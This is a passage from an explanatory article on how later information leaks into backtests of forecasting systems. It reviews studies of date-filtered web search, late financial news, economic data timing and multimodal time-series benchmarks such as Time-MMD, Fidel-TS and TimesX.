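The set contained no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the decline to older pages having had longer to pick up updates. The two engines gave similar results, which supports this explanation, although differences between each year's questions may also have contributed. Choosing recent questions therefore reduces leakage, but more than a quarter of the pages for the newest questions still contained information from after the reference date.

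### How later facts get past the filter

A date filter assigns a single date to each page and compares it with the chosen cutoff. The model then reads the page as it stands on the day of the test. The filter works only if the date is right and nobody has changed the page since that date. El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways it fails.

Google's date filter goes by a page's age, so it can let through information that publishers added to an old page later. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of North Korean missile tests that had first appeared in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023, as they must for such a reference work to stay useful.

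Later information can also appear in the material around an article. For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later than the reference date. Next to it, the website displayed links to related articles, and one preview mentioned a launch in December 2023. The article's date was correct, so a stricter date check would not have helped, but a program that extracts only the main text might have. Paleka and colleagues point out that comments and advertisements can leak information in the same way.

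The date may be wrong, as it was on the page that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. Some evaluators run a second check on the dates given on the pages themselves, and this page would have passed. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. They limited the search to January to September of that year, but one result dated 14 January highlighted the prize.

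Fourth, a page can reveal later information by what it leaves out, as the CNN timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran did by mentioning no war. Google returned the page for a search limited to before October 2021, even though its address contains "2025/06". Checking dates in web addresses would have caught the error.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested another reason leaks might be so common. Google seems to have dropped many old articles from its index, which would leave misdated pages as a larger share of what remains. If a search matches 1,000 old pages and 50 misdated ones, about 5% of the results are misdated. If 800 of the old pages disappear, the share rises to 20%, even though no more pages are misdated than before. This is a conjecture, since outsiders can't inspect the index.

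### How much the leaks improve a forecast

In their forecasting experiment on 93 questions from 2025, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b four different sets of the pages they had collected from Google:

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
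| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

A developer who compared this model with and without search on these questions would have credited the search tool with a large gain that came almost entirely from leaks.

With strongly leaking pages, half of the forecasts were within 12 percentage points of the outcome, compared with 32 points for clean pages. The mean was still 0.108, so a minority of forecasts must have been badly wrong even though the model had been given the answer. The instructions may have contributed to this by warning the model that the snippets might conflict or have unclear dates, stating that the criteria for settling the question "have not yet been satisfied", and recommending extra weight on the status quo. A model without such warnings might have copied the answer more readily.

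Oddly, the model did slightly worse with only the pages that revealed the answer than when it also had pages with a score of 3. El Lahib and colleagues think the additional pages corroborated the answer and kept the model from misreading a single snippet. That is plausible, but two confident mistakes could also produce the difference, which averages 0.021 per question, or about 2 points of squared error in total over 93 questions.

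Part of the gain may have other explanations. The clean set was about 15 times as large as the strongly leaking one, and there was no test with five clean pages, so the model may have benefited from having less to read. The judge also knew the outcomes. If it sometimes mistook an old page for a new one because the page pointed to the right answer, the model would have received old pages selected for being right. The judge and the forecaster were also the same model, so they may have shared misreadings, as El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge. These explanations are unlikely to account for most of the gain, which cut the score by more than half.

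The gain is not the average inflation of a backtest, however, because the researchers selected the questions for having a page that revealed the answer and gave the model the leaking pages on their own. A rough calculation shows how far dilution could reduce it. Suppose that 41% of questions have such a page, as on Google, and that the model scores 0.108 on those and 0.242 on the rest. The average would be

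0.41 × 0.108 + 0.59 × 0.242 ≈ 0.187.

Now suppose the model reads only 10 of 100 pages, chosen at random, and that 3 of the 100 reveal the answer. The probability that it reads at least one of them is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%.

Leaks would then affect about 11% of all questions, and the average would be 0.227. The apparent gain would shrink from 0.134 to 0.015, which is still five times the 0.003 margin by which Hsieh and colleagues' system beat the crowd. The true figure for a system that reads ten pages could be well above 0.015, because forecasting systems select the most relevant pages rather than random ones, and a page containing the outcome is usually very relevant.

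### Ranking with hindsight

The searches for "jan 6" and "wuhan" suggested that the order of the results can reveal something about later events even if the pages are old. The top result for "jan 6" was an ordinary leak, a page with the wrong date. The article about the Electoral College below it really was old, and only its high ranking was suspicious.

In a LessWrong comment on FiveThirtyNine's announcement, the writer Gwern Branwen described how later events could change search rankings in a way that helps a forecaster. If Israel attacks Iran, earlier articles that predicted an attack gain readers and rank higher, while articles that argued the opposite rank lower or disappear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point about links. If Israel invaded Lebanon, new articles would link to old ones that had speculated about an invasion, and search engines would rank the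 old ones higher.

Suppose that on the reference date half of the articles on a subject described an attack as likely, and that a model's forecast roughly matches the share of such articles among the ten it reads. A fair selection would produce a forecast of 50%. If an attack then happens and today's search ranking puts eight of these articles in the top ten, the forecast rises to 80% and its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. Every sentence the model read was public before the reference date, so checking the documents would not reveal a problem.

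Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this with several more searches. A search for "October 7", limited to before 2022, prominently showed articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became widely associated with it only after the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. For comparison, a search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly results about the date itself, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, fought on 18 June 1815. A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, had a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal among its top five results, although he was then 14 and known mainly to visitors of a forum for Barcelona fans.

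Another of their examples is less convincing. A search for "TV show fantasy", limited to before 2011, prominently returned a discussion of the book *Game of Thrones*. But HBO had already ordered the series in 2010, so the discussion could have ranked highly at the time. Nobody can rerun such searches on the engine as it was then to compare the results. Paleka and colleagues chose the examples by hand and describe them as grounds for a strong suspicion.

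The audit by El Lahib and colleagues indirectly tests whether hindsight in the search ranking improves forecasts, though they did not design it for this purpose. The clean pages in their forecasting experiment came from today's Google, so any hindsight in its ranking affected which pages the model received. If the ranking had favoured articles that proved right, the model should have forecast better with those pages than with none, but its scores were practically identical. This suggests that the effect was small on those 93 questions. However, the model received over 70 clean pages for each question, most of what the searches returned, and a system that reads only the top five or ten results depends much more on their order.

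Paleka and colleagues suggest fixing this with either an older search model or a simple method such as TF-IDF, which scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Any information TF-IDF has about which articles later became important comes from word frequencies in the collection. Both methods would probably find worse documents, so the backtest would underestimate a model that normally works with a good search engine.

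### Discarding pages that look leaked

Evaluators can also let the search engine return what it likes and then remove the pages that contain later information.

The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has four safeguards against later information. A date filter removes pages dated after the reference date. A language model then reads the remaining pages and rejects any that contain information from after the reference date, whatever date the page carries. The system also limits the dates that its other tools can request, and blocks the websites used to settle the questions. The date filter is still useful because without it the language model would have to read and reject most of the search results.

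A filter that reads the text can catch an updated article that a date filter misses, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose it catches 90% of the pages that reveal an answer, and a question has three such pages. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one page gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Undated text is particularly hard to filter. A sentence such as "the president signed the bill on Tuesday" doesn't show that it is too recent, and a model can't recognise the event as too recent if it happened after the model's training cutoff.

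Even a filter that catches every leak can bias the score. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article discarded because of a later update may originally have contained information that pointed to the wrong outcome. For example, three of ten articles about a planned merger might report that it is about to collapse. If the merger goes through and the publishers add corrections to those three, the filter removes them. The model then reads only the seven articles that were right from the start, while a forecaster on the reference date would have had to weigh all ten. This makes the model look better than it is.

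Discarding pages that contain later information can also bias a score downward. For a forecaster in November 2021, the database of North Korean missile launches, which then ended in 2021, was one of the best sources available. A filter that rejects the page because it now includes launches from 2023 also removes the earlier entries, so the model can't use them. The overall effect of discarding pages on a score probably depends on the questions, and El Lahib and colleagues did not test any remedies.

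In both examples, an edit made after the reference date determines what the model may read. A pipeline with such a filter can still look ahead under Fonseca's definition, because without the later edit the filter would have kept the page and the forecast might have been different. Removing only the later sentences would keep more of the old material, but it couldn't restore text that an editor had overwritten. An evaluator needs a copy of the page from before the reference date to recover that text, which is why El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored snapshots of the web.

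## Financial news and data that arrive after the move they seem to explain

An article with the right date and no later edits can still mislead an evaluator if it was published after the price move used for scoring. Suppose a company reports weak sales at 10:00, its shares fall 6% within minutes, and a news site publishes a story at 10:32. A model that labels the story bad news for the company will match the day's return, whether it relied on the sales figures or on the story's mention of the fall. In both cases, a trader acting on the story would have been too late to sell before the fall.

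Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, call sentences such as "AAPL surged 5% into the close" literal label statements, a form of description leakage if the model has to predict that day's return. The review also describes an experiment in which people saw the front page of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* and bet on the direction of the market. Their bets were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of the players lost money. Knowing the news in advance seems to help predict returns much less than being told what prices did.

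### A test of news reading against the market

Feng and colleagues tried to measure how much of the agreement between a model and the market comes from late news. They followed the 100 most traded companies in the S&P 500 for 115 weeks, from July 2024 to September 2026, using headlines and summaries from the newswire Benzinga. A program replaced the company's name with a code, made the dates relative and turned amounts into rough ranges before each item was given to the model, a version of GPT-4.1 mini.

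The model then answered a fixed list of questions. One was how the reported development changed the company's business prospects, on five levels from "clearly harmful" to "clearly helpful". The model gave each level a probability, and the researchers averaged the levels, weighted by these probabilities. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, probabilities of 20% for level 3, 50% for level 4 and 30% for level 5 give an average of 4.1.

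They compared this number with the share's abnormal return, which removes the part of a movement that the whole market shares:

abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return,

where β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a share with a β of 1.2 falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2.8%. The event window covered the trading session of the event and the next one. For each week, the researchers calculated the Spearman rank correlation between judgments and abnormal returns. It is 1 if the two put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They fixed this test in advance and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan before unlocking the results.

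Over 27,556 items, the weekly correlation averaged 0.119, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.098 to 0.140. Memorised outcomes can't explain it, because the correlation was still 0.115 in the 73 weeks after the model's release.

When the researchers then measured from the first trade after an item appeared to the close of the next session, the correlation was 0.023 (0.005 to 0.041), about a fifth of the original figure. The correlation for tone scores from FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial text, also fell, from 0.094 over the event window to 0.004 from publication. Feng and colleagues specified these timing analyses only after they had unlocked the results, so the analyses are exploratory, unlike the main test.

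### Late articles and articles that report the move

Much of the drop seems to come from late publication. US companies must file their results with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which records when it accepts each filing. Of 2,709 earnings items with a matching filing, 72% appeared after the filing, with a median delay of 32 minutes. Across all earnings news, the correlation was 0.226 over the event window and −0.012 when measured from publication.

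Articles that state the price move explain a smaller part of the correlation. Feng and colleagues searched for such statements with a fixed text pattern. The correlation was 0.341 on the items it flagged, but removing them lowered the overall correlation only from 0.119 to 0.089. The researchers coded 200 items by hand and estimated that the pattern caught about 65% of the statements and that about 10.6% of all items reported the move. When they also used a second model to find such statements, the correlation on the remaining items was 0.080, still well above 0.023.

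The results differ by author and by time of day:

| Items | Share flagged as reporting the move | Correlation over the event window | Correlation from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.1% | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| Benzinga's news desk | 0.6% | 0.088 | 0.021 |
| Named contributors | 19.0% | 0.173 | 0.032 |
| Published before the market opened | – | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| Published during trading | – | 0.155 | 0.020 |
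| Published after the close or on other days | – | 0.060 | −0.018 |

Agreement was highest where the article was most likely to report the move or to have been published after part of it. A system tested mainly on contributors' articles would look about twice as good as one tested on desk reports, although agreement with moves after publication differs little between the two kinds of article.

A model can understand the news correctly and still show a low correlation after publication. If traders absorb an earnings report within half an hour, even a perfect reading of a later story would predict little of the price movement that follows. The desk items are better evidence of understanding, because almost none of them state the price move, yet the model's judgments still had a correlation of 0.088 with the market's reaction. That correlation may partly reflect hindsight in the journalists'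 choice of facts.

The check against company filings does not depend on prices. The probability that the model gave to "earnings results" separated items with a matching filing from the rest with an AUC of 0.833. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random matching item above a random non-matching one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUCs for deals (0.611) and management changes (0.557) were much lower, though the filings' legal categories are coarse. The model could evidently recognise an earnings report, but recognising the type of an event is easier than judging what it means for the company.

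To estimate what a faster reader might have gained, Feng and colleagues also treated the model's judgments as if they had been made at the moment of the SEC filing. Their correlation with the subsequent return was 0.088 (interval 0.001 to 0.174), but exploiting it would have required trading outside regular hours. With a purchase at the next regular session, the correlation was −0.021. Both estimates are generous, because the model read articles written after the filing, some of which may have reported the early move.

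### No help in ranking shares for the following week

The researchers also tested whether the judgments were useful. Their system traded once a week, at the first market open after it chose its shares. For 81% of the items, the event window had closed by then.

The test, also fixed in advance, compared the system with an otherwise identical version that used only calculated features, without the model's judgments. Adding the judgments changed the rank correlation with the following week's returns by −0.016 (−0.029 to −0.002), so they did not improve the ranking and may have made it slightly worse. Neither version ranked shares detectably better than chance.

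The test might have missed a small benefit. In a trial run, the component that learns from past weeks recovered only 37% of a planted artificial signal. A simpler comparison that bypassed this component also found almost no correlation between the judgments and the returns of the traded week (−0.004, with an interval of −0.019 to 0.011). In a backtest scored over the event window, the model would have appeared to have a skill that was of no detectable benefit to this system.

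Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators who run such tests always report the correlation measured from publication onward alongside the correlation over the event window. This takes little extra work where news items have accurate time stamps and prices are available by the minute. With only daily prices, an evaluator can't separate the part of a day's return that came before an article from the part that came after it.

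### How much financial news is late

Benzinga is one newswire, and the 100 companies are among the most closely watched in the world. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of events in 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks, published between 2023 and 2026. The articles come from a commercial product of Zanista AI, where two of the researchers work, but finding that public news is mostly late does little to promote that product.

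Abnormal returns here count as positive when they go in the direction of the news, such as a fall on bad news. The cumulative return, starting five days before publication, reached 0.579% by the close of publication day but had shrunk to 0.204% twenty days later. Judged by those later prices, the move by the close of publication day was, on average, larger than the news justified.

The size of the move varied with the type of source. In the days up to and including publication, shares had moved 0.86% in the direction of articles in the mainstream media and 1.07% in the direction of articles on sites that offer analysis to private investors. For company and regulatory press releases, the figure was −0.06%. A press release is usually the event itself, whereas much of the other coverage is about shares that are already moving. Press releases are therefore better for testing whether a model can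 judge an event, provided the model can discount their promotional tone.

Repetition adds to the problem, since 55% of the articles were follow-up coverage of a story already running. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only first reports, the movement up to and including the day of earnings news fell from 1.41% to 1.02%, so even first reports came largely after the move. They don't claim that the remaining 1.02% was all anticipation, because journalists also write about moves that have already happened.

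When a rumour precedes an official report, a model could pick an article on the right subject and still be wrong about the cause. Share prices moved 0.36% on average in the rumour's direction on the day it appeared, but only 0.01% on the day of the next non-rumour report of the same type, which was usually the confirmation. A model that attributed a rise to the official announcement of a takeover would sound convincing, but the price would have risen when the rumour appeared.

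A general trend can also look like an effect of news. Kargarzadeh and colleagues tested a strategy that bet against the tone of news about small companies' product launches and partnerships. It earned 15.8% a year before costs, but betting against every small company that appeared in the news, whatever the articles said, earned 15.9%. Small companies' shares had lagged the benchmark throughout the period, with or without news, so the strategy's return is not evidence that investors overreact to such news.

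### Assigning a cause to a change already known

Feng and colleagues tried to keep the price move out of what the model read, but Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately included it. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, they wanted to train a system to predict how news moves prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. They had prices and articles but no record of which article had caused which price change, so they asked a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, to judge this in hindsight.

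For each price change, the model received the market's question, 17 days of prices including the change, and one candidate article. It then scored how likely the article was to have driven the change. It was instructed to consider whether a rational trader would have pushed the price in the observed direction after reading the article, whether the price would have moved anyway, and whether the article contained new information. It was also instructed to give a score of zero to any article that pointed in the wrong direction.

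Yu and colleagues turned the scores into weights that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of article i as a fraction, its odds are oᵢ = sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ), and its weight, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

πᵢ = oᵢ / (1 + Σ oⱼ),

where the 1 stands for the possibility that no article was responsible. A single article with a score of 0.95 has odds of 19 and a weight of 95%. Two articles with scores of 0.75 have odds of 3 each, so each gets 3/7, or 43%, and the remaining 14% goes to "no article". The "no article" option is important, because without it the weights would force a cause onto every change.

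The model's attribution of one price rise to a news article looks plausible. In a prediction market on whether the Bank of Japan would raise its interest rate by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025, the price rose from 0.690 to 0.844 after an article reported that the bank would consider the "pros and cons" of an increase. The model gave this article a score of 0.95. The article appeared before the price rose, was about that decision and gave traders a reason to raise their estimate.

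In the second case, the price of a contract on whether Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave 0.75 to an article saying that Ethereum was trading flat. It also often named the same article as the cause of price changes in other contracts on Ethereum's price, whichever way they had moved. One piece of news can push two contracts in opposite directions if one is a bet on a rise and the other on a fall, but a report of flat trading hardly explains a sharp move in either. The model seems to have named the article as a cause simply because it was about Ethereum.

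This mistake occurred even though all the candidate articles were dated before the closing price that the model had to explain. Because the data contain only one price per day, an article published at noon about a jump that morning still precedes the closing price. Any search that admits articles from the day of the change can therefore admit some that follow the move.

The share of changes attributed to news also depends heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3.5-397B attributed 11.9% of the changes to a cause in the news, while the smaller Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8%, so their answers on whether there was such a cause must differ for at least 35.9% of the changes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attribution by a model "does not formally certify causation".

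Hindsight also affected part of their evaluation. The finished system forecasts without seeing the change. It predicted the direction correctly for 84.5% of the Kalshi changes for which the large model had found a cause, compared with 58.9% of all Kalshi changes. For Polymarket the figures were 68.5% and 53.5%. Articles that pointed the wrong way were supposed to score zero, so the changes for which the large model had found a cause are largely those where some article had pointed the right way. This favours any system that infers the direction from the news. Nobody knows in advance which changes will have a fitting article, so the figures for all changes better indicate how the system would perform in use.

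### Economic figures that carry an earlier month's label

Economic data can also seem to explain a move that came before their release, as the invented country's inflation rate did. The US consumer price index for a given month comes out about ten days after the month ends, too late to inform decisions that a backtest makes on the month's last day.

Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, built a forecaster that avoids this. At the end of each month from April 2023 to March 2026, it ranked seven US equity style factors, portfolios that favour shares with a certain characteristic, such as a low price relative to book value. It used inflation and unemployment figures with a one-month lag. For the current month's inflation, it used a nowcast, an estimate made before the official figure is published. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes one every day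 and keeps an archive, so the researchers could look up the estimate as it stood on each decision date.

The forecaster retrieves past months instead of news articles. It searches the record since 1990, except the latest 12 months, for the four months most similar in growth, inflation, interest rates and market volatility. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns these four months into a single rule, such as raising one factor's score and lowering another's. The same model then scores the seven factors, using the rules from recent months and summaries of recent central-bank and inflation news.

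Guan and Chen measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the factors for each of the 36 months:

| Method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the nowcast | 0.009 | 0.088 |
| Language model with the nowcast | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Average of the four most similar months, no language model | 0.161 | 0.070 |
| Average of the eight most similar months, no language model | 0.179 | 0.133 |

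The nowcast improved the median the most, which suggests that timely information about inflation is valuable and that leaking the unreleased official figure could also improve results. But the evidence is weak because monthly correlations varied with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The standard error of a 36-month mean is therefore roughly 0.45/√36 = 0.075, and the 95% interval for the full system's mean runs from −0.02 to 0.28. Guan and Chen say that the nowcast also helped the method without a language model, but elsewhere they write that this method doesn't need the nowcast to find similar months. If so, something other than the nowcast produced that method's median of 0.161.

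The language model itself may have contributed little. Guan and Chen see a possible advantage in the model's higher mean, compared with a simple method that averages four similar months. When the simple method averages eight months, it also matches that mean. Guan and Chen had chosen four in advance and tried eight only as a check, so this is not a fair comparison, but it does suggest that the advantage is fragile.

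The model's best month was December 2024, with a rank correlation of 0.964. Its rule for that month was to raise the score of value shares, those with a low price relative to book value, because they had done well in similar conditions. Contrary to this rule, the model's final ranking put value second from bottom, which is where it finished. Keeping later figures out of a backtest doesn't ensure that a model's stated reasons explain its forecasts.

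Moving a series back by a month does not remove later revisions. The nowcast archive is point-in-time data, but Guan and Chen do not say whether their inflation and unemployment series are. Revisions to these series are usually small, so they probably had little effect on the results. A one-month shift would not be enough for figures with large revisions, such as economic growth.

Guan and Chen did not run a version with the unreleased inflation figure, so they identified the leak but did not measure how much it would have raised the score.

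### Changing one timing convention at a time

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes comparisons of this kind for daily share prices and trading volumes. It tests six kinds of forecasting model, none of them a language model, on 439 US and 186 Chinese stocks, with test years from 2016 to 2024.

In the clean version, a model uses data up to the close of one day and buys at the next day's open. The researchers then changed one convention and kept everything else the same, including the split between training and test years. They measured the effect on the Sharpe ratio after trading costs, which is the average return divided by its volatility. For comparison, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 in the period Feng and colleagues studied.

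The table gives the results for three of the models on US stocks, with forecasts five trading days ahead. Ridge is a form of linear regression, momentum simply ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days, and the transformer is a neural network. The first row is the clean Sharpe ratio and the others are changes from it:

| Convention | Ridge | Momentum | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 0.68 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
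| Rolling averages extend three days into the future | +19.43 | 0.00 | +9.19 |
| Buy at the open, using the whole day's data | +21.65 | +5.41 | +6.09 |
| Scale the inputs using all years, including later ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Estimate links between shares from past and future returns | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| Buy at the same close that the decision uses | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.41 |

Ratios of 20 are implausibly high, and the researchers present them as a sign of a broken test. Both harmful conventions give the model part of the return it has to predict. Suppose a share opens at 100, closes at 104 and opens the next morning at 104.5. If a backtest gives the model the whole first day's data but records a purchase at that day's open, the model buys at 100 with the 104 close in its input, which therefore already contains most of the gain to 104.5.

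Buying at the close is also impossible in practice, because a trader can't calculate a signal from the closing price and trade at that price in the same instant. This error makes trading look slightly easier than it is, but it doesn't reveal the answer, because the backtest scores the model on the return from 104 to the next close and the input contains nothing about that return. Scaling is harmless to ridge regression because subtracting a slightly different average from every share's data, and dividing by a slightly different spread, hardly changes which share ranks first.

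Momentum is a useful check because its score doesn't use the rolling averages. Letting them extend into the future should therefore have no effect, and it had none. For ridge, the researchers also ran a test that kept the purchase at the open but replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. The Sharpe ratio for 2024 fell by 35.35 on US stocks and by 20.43 on Chinese ones, which confirms that the later prices had produced the gain.

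Zhang and colleagues describe the other three conventions as weak in most settings. Averaged over the four more complex kinds of model on US stocks, they added between 0.07 and 0.10 to the Sharpe ratio. But scaling with later years raised the transformer's ratio from −0.20 to 0.18, and buying at the same close raised it to 0.21. Some of this may be chance, since other combinations got worse by similar amounts. A false gain of 0.4 still matters because it looks credible, unlike a Sharpe ratio of 20, and could decide which of two models ranks higher.

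The benchmark contains no documents, so its figures can't be applied to retrieval, though the same mechanism probably operates there. A news article distorts the evaluation most when it describes part of the return used for scoring, as a story from 10:32 does if the return is measured from the previous close. A later article that is unrelated to that return may have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues also changed only one convention at a time, while real backtests may combine several.

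### Random and chronological splits of financial news

A different kind of temporal leak can arise before a model reads any test article. Many studies randomly split news articles into training and test sets for a classifier. The classifier may then be trained on a 4 June article that reports how a merger turned out and tested on a 3 June article about the same merger. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that more than half of all articles are follow-up coverage, so such pairs must be common.

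Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, compared random splits with chronological ones, which train only on articles from before the test period. They used 49,799 articles to test how well classifiers predicted whether a share would rise or fall. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Random splits gave scores up to 6.5 times as high as chronological splits.

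That factor can mislead because it is 0.076 divided by about 0.012, and small denominators produce large ratios. Another classifier scored 0.033 with the chronological split and 0.178 with the random one. Its ratio was only 5.4, but its absolute gain was more than twice as large. For a version of FinBERT trained further on these articles, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.75 when the researchers made both test sets the same size. They recommend looking at the difference as well as the ratio. With the chronological split, no method did much better than guessing on general news. The signal was clearer only for news of mergers and acquisitions, at 0.138, and it disappeared in a collection of older US articles.

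The audit examines the split between training and test data, and none of its classifiers retrieved documents. The later information entered through training, as it does with memorised outcomes, so a chronological split can keep it out. That split does not exclude a document that a model retrieves while answering, or a test article that reports the price move the model is supposed to predict. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend both keeping all posts about one event on the same side of the split and removing text that reveals the price change.

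## Time-series benchmarks whose text was collected afterwards

Financial newswires timestamp every item, but there is no such feed for flu cases, droughts or gasoline prices. Researchers testing whether text improves forecasts of these have to find the text themselves, sometimes decades after the events. *Time-MMD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected text this way for nine subjects, and other researchers now often use the benchmark to test new systems.

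### How Time-MMD pairs numbers with text

The flu numbers are the weekly share of US patients with flu-like symptoms since 1997. Some of the text comes from the weekly flu reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rest comes from the top ten Google results for "influenza" and "epidemic" for each week since 1980. Across all subjects, 84% of the reports contained something relevant, compared with 17% of the search results. But the search results covered about 91% of the numerical series, and the reports only 34%.

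The language model Llama3-70B then filtered and summarised each text. It was instructed to keep what was useful for predicting the series and to list facts, analysis and predictions separately, in at most three sentences each. Every summary has a start date and an end date.

The accompanying software, MM-TSFlib, matches text to numbers by date. For each forecast, it takes the most recent texts whose end dates are before the end date of the last number in the input. Forecasting models with access to the text beat their number-only versions in 95% of more than 1,000 experiments, and their mean squared error was on average more than 15% lower.

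### Where later information can enter

The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, so every page found for a week in the 1980s went online years later. Some of these pages may be faithful copies of old newspapers, but others may have the faults that El Lahib and colleagues found in date-filtered search, such as wrong dates and later additions.

The summaries can also contain the value that a model has to predict. Liu and colleagues present one as an example of accurate work, and it includes the fact that 47.73% of the contiguous United States was in moderate to exceptional drought at the end of June 2022. A model forecasting from the end of July could legitimately use this figure, but a model forecasting from the end of May would be given the answer.

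The researchers checked the reports' dates by hand, using release notes or the contents. A date taken from the contents may be the end of the period the report covers rather than the day it was published. The matching rule partly allows for this delay in monthly reports, because the newest one it admits at the end of July is June's, which is probably out by then. But the rule could admit an annual report on 2015 at the end of January 2016, even if the report appeared only in autumn 2016 and mentioned events from that summer.

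The model that wrote the summaries may also have added later information. Llama3-70B has a training cutoff of December 2023, and most of the text is older. When it summarises a flu report from 2008, its training data may include how that season ended. The researchers checked 100 texts by hand and found that the model had made up 8 of 127 facts, though it had marked 5 of the 8 as its own. This kind of check can catch facts that the model added, but it can't detect that a source was written after its listed date.

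Time-MMD's main safeguard is to separate facts from predictions, because the researchers worried that a forecasting model could copy expert predictions, such as the outlook section of a flu report. But a prediction published before the reference date isn't a leak. If a misdated page contained a later fact, that fact would still count as a fact and stay in the benchmark.

### Text known on a schedule

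Xu and colleagues argue that collecting text afterwards risks both temporal leakage and description leakage, where the text states the value to be predicted. They base this on how Time-MMD gathered its text and don't count leaked passages. In their own benchmark, Fidel-TS, they try to avoid both kinds of leakage by using only scheduled text, such as weather forecasts and planned room occupancy. They pair this text with frequent measurements of solar power, electricity grids, traffic, the atmosphere and the rooms of a university building.

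The availability date of a weather forecast is the time it was issued. A model predicting from Monday could not have used a forecast for Friday that was issued on Thursday. But the benchmark's software selects text by the period it describes, and takes any text that falls within the forecast window, the period the model has to predict. This avoids leakage only if the text was issued before the window opened. Xu and colleagues call the text for Jena a weather forecast, but for the other places they refer to weather data or information, which could mean the weather that actually occurred.

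The results give some reason for concern. The table compares the best model that uses only numbers with FIATS, a model from the same research group that reads text from the forecast window. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Next day, numbers only | Next day, FIATS | Next 30 days, numbers only | Next 30 days, FIATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German solar and wind power | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.155 | 0.094 |
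| Calgary solar panels | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 0.183 |
| Jena atmosphere | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.647 | 0.502 |
| New York traffic speed | 0.581 | 0.407 | 1.275 | 0.710 |
| California electricity grid | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.536 | 0.600 |

Weather forecasts have little skill beyond about two weeks, so the benefit of text issued before the window opened should mostly fade over 30 days. But the reduction in error grew from 6% to 22% for Jena and from 30% to 44% for New York traffic, and shrank only from 48% to 39% for German power. One explanation is that the text includes observed weather, or forecasts issued during the window. FIATS may also have other advantages, since it reads descriptions of each sensor, and weather alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain for traffic. Recording when each forecast was issued would show whether the text included later information.

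Sensor failures create a smaller problem. When a sensor is down for a long time, Xu and colleagues set its values to zero and add a note such as "sensor downtime" to the database that holds the other text. Giving a model this note for the forecast window reveals that the sensor will fail, which nobody could have foreseen, and that its values will be zero. These gaps make up less than 0.2% of every dataset, so they can't have affected the results much.

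Restricting the text to schedules also meant leaving out economics, politics and health care, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Fidel-TS can test whether a model knows how clouds affect solar power, but not whether it can pick out the one announcement among hundreds that will move the price of oil, which is much of what people want from a model that reads news. The restriction is stricter than the definition of a leak requires, since it also excludes news published before the reference date.

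### Events proposed by an agent that sees the series

Haoxin Liu, the lead author of Time-MMD, has since worked on a benchmark that keeps the news. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, introduce TimesX, which covers 190 series of commodity prices, exchange rates and weekly Google search interest. Language-model agents collect the events in four steps:

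1. The hypothesizer looks for peaks in the series and searches the web for events that could explain them.
2. The verifier opens the cited pages, checks the claims and records when the news appeared and when the event took place.
3. The enricher searches for missing details, using Google's date limits to stay within about a week of the event.
4. The synthesizer writes the final description, settles the date and drops any event it can't confirm, which happened to about 32% of the candidates.

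For cotton prices in the first three months of 2024, the hypothesizer found ten peaks and proposed 14 events. One was a weekly report on US export sales. The cited page no longer existed, and the verifier couldn't confirm the sales figure elsewhere, so the system discarded the event.

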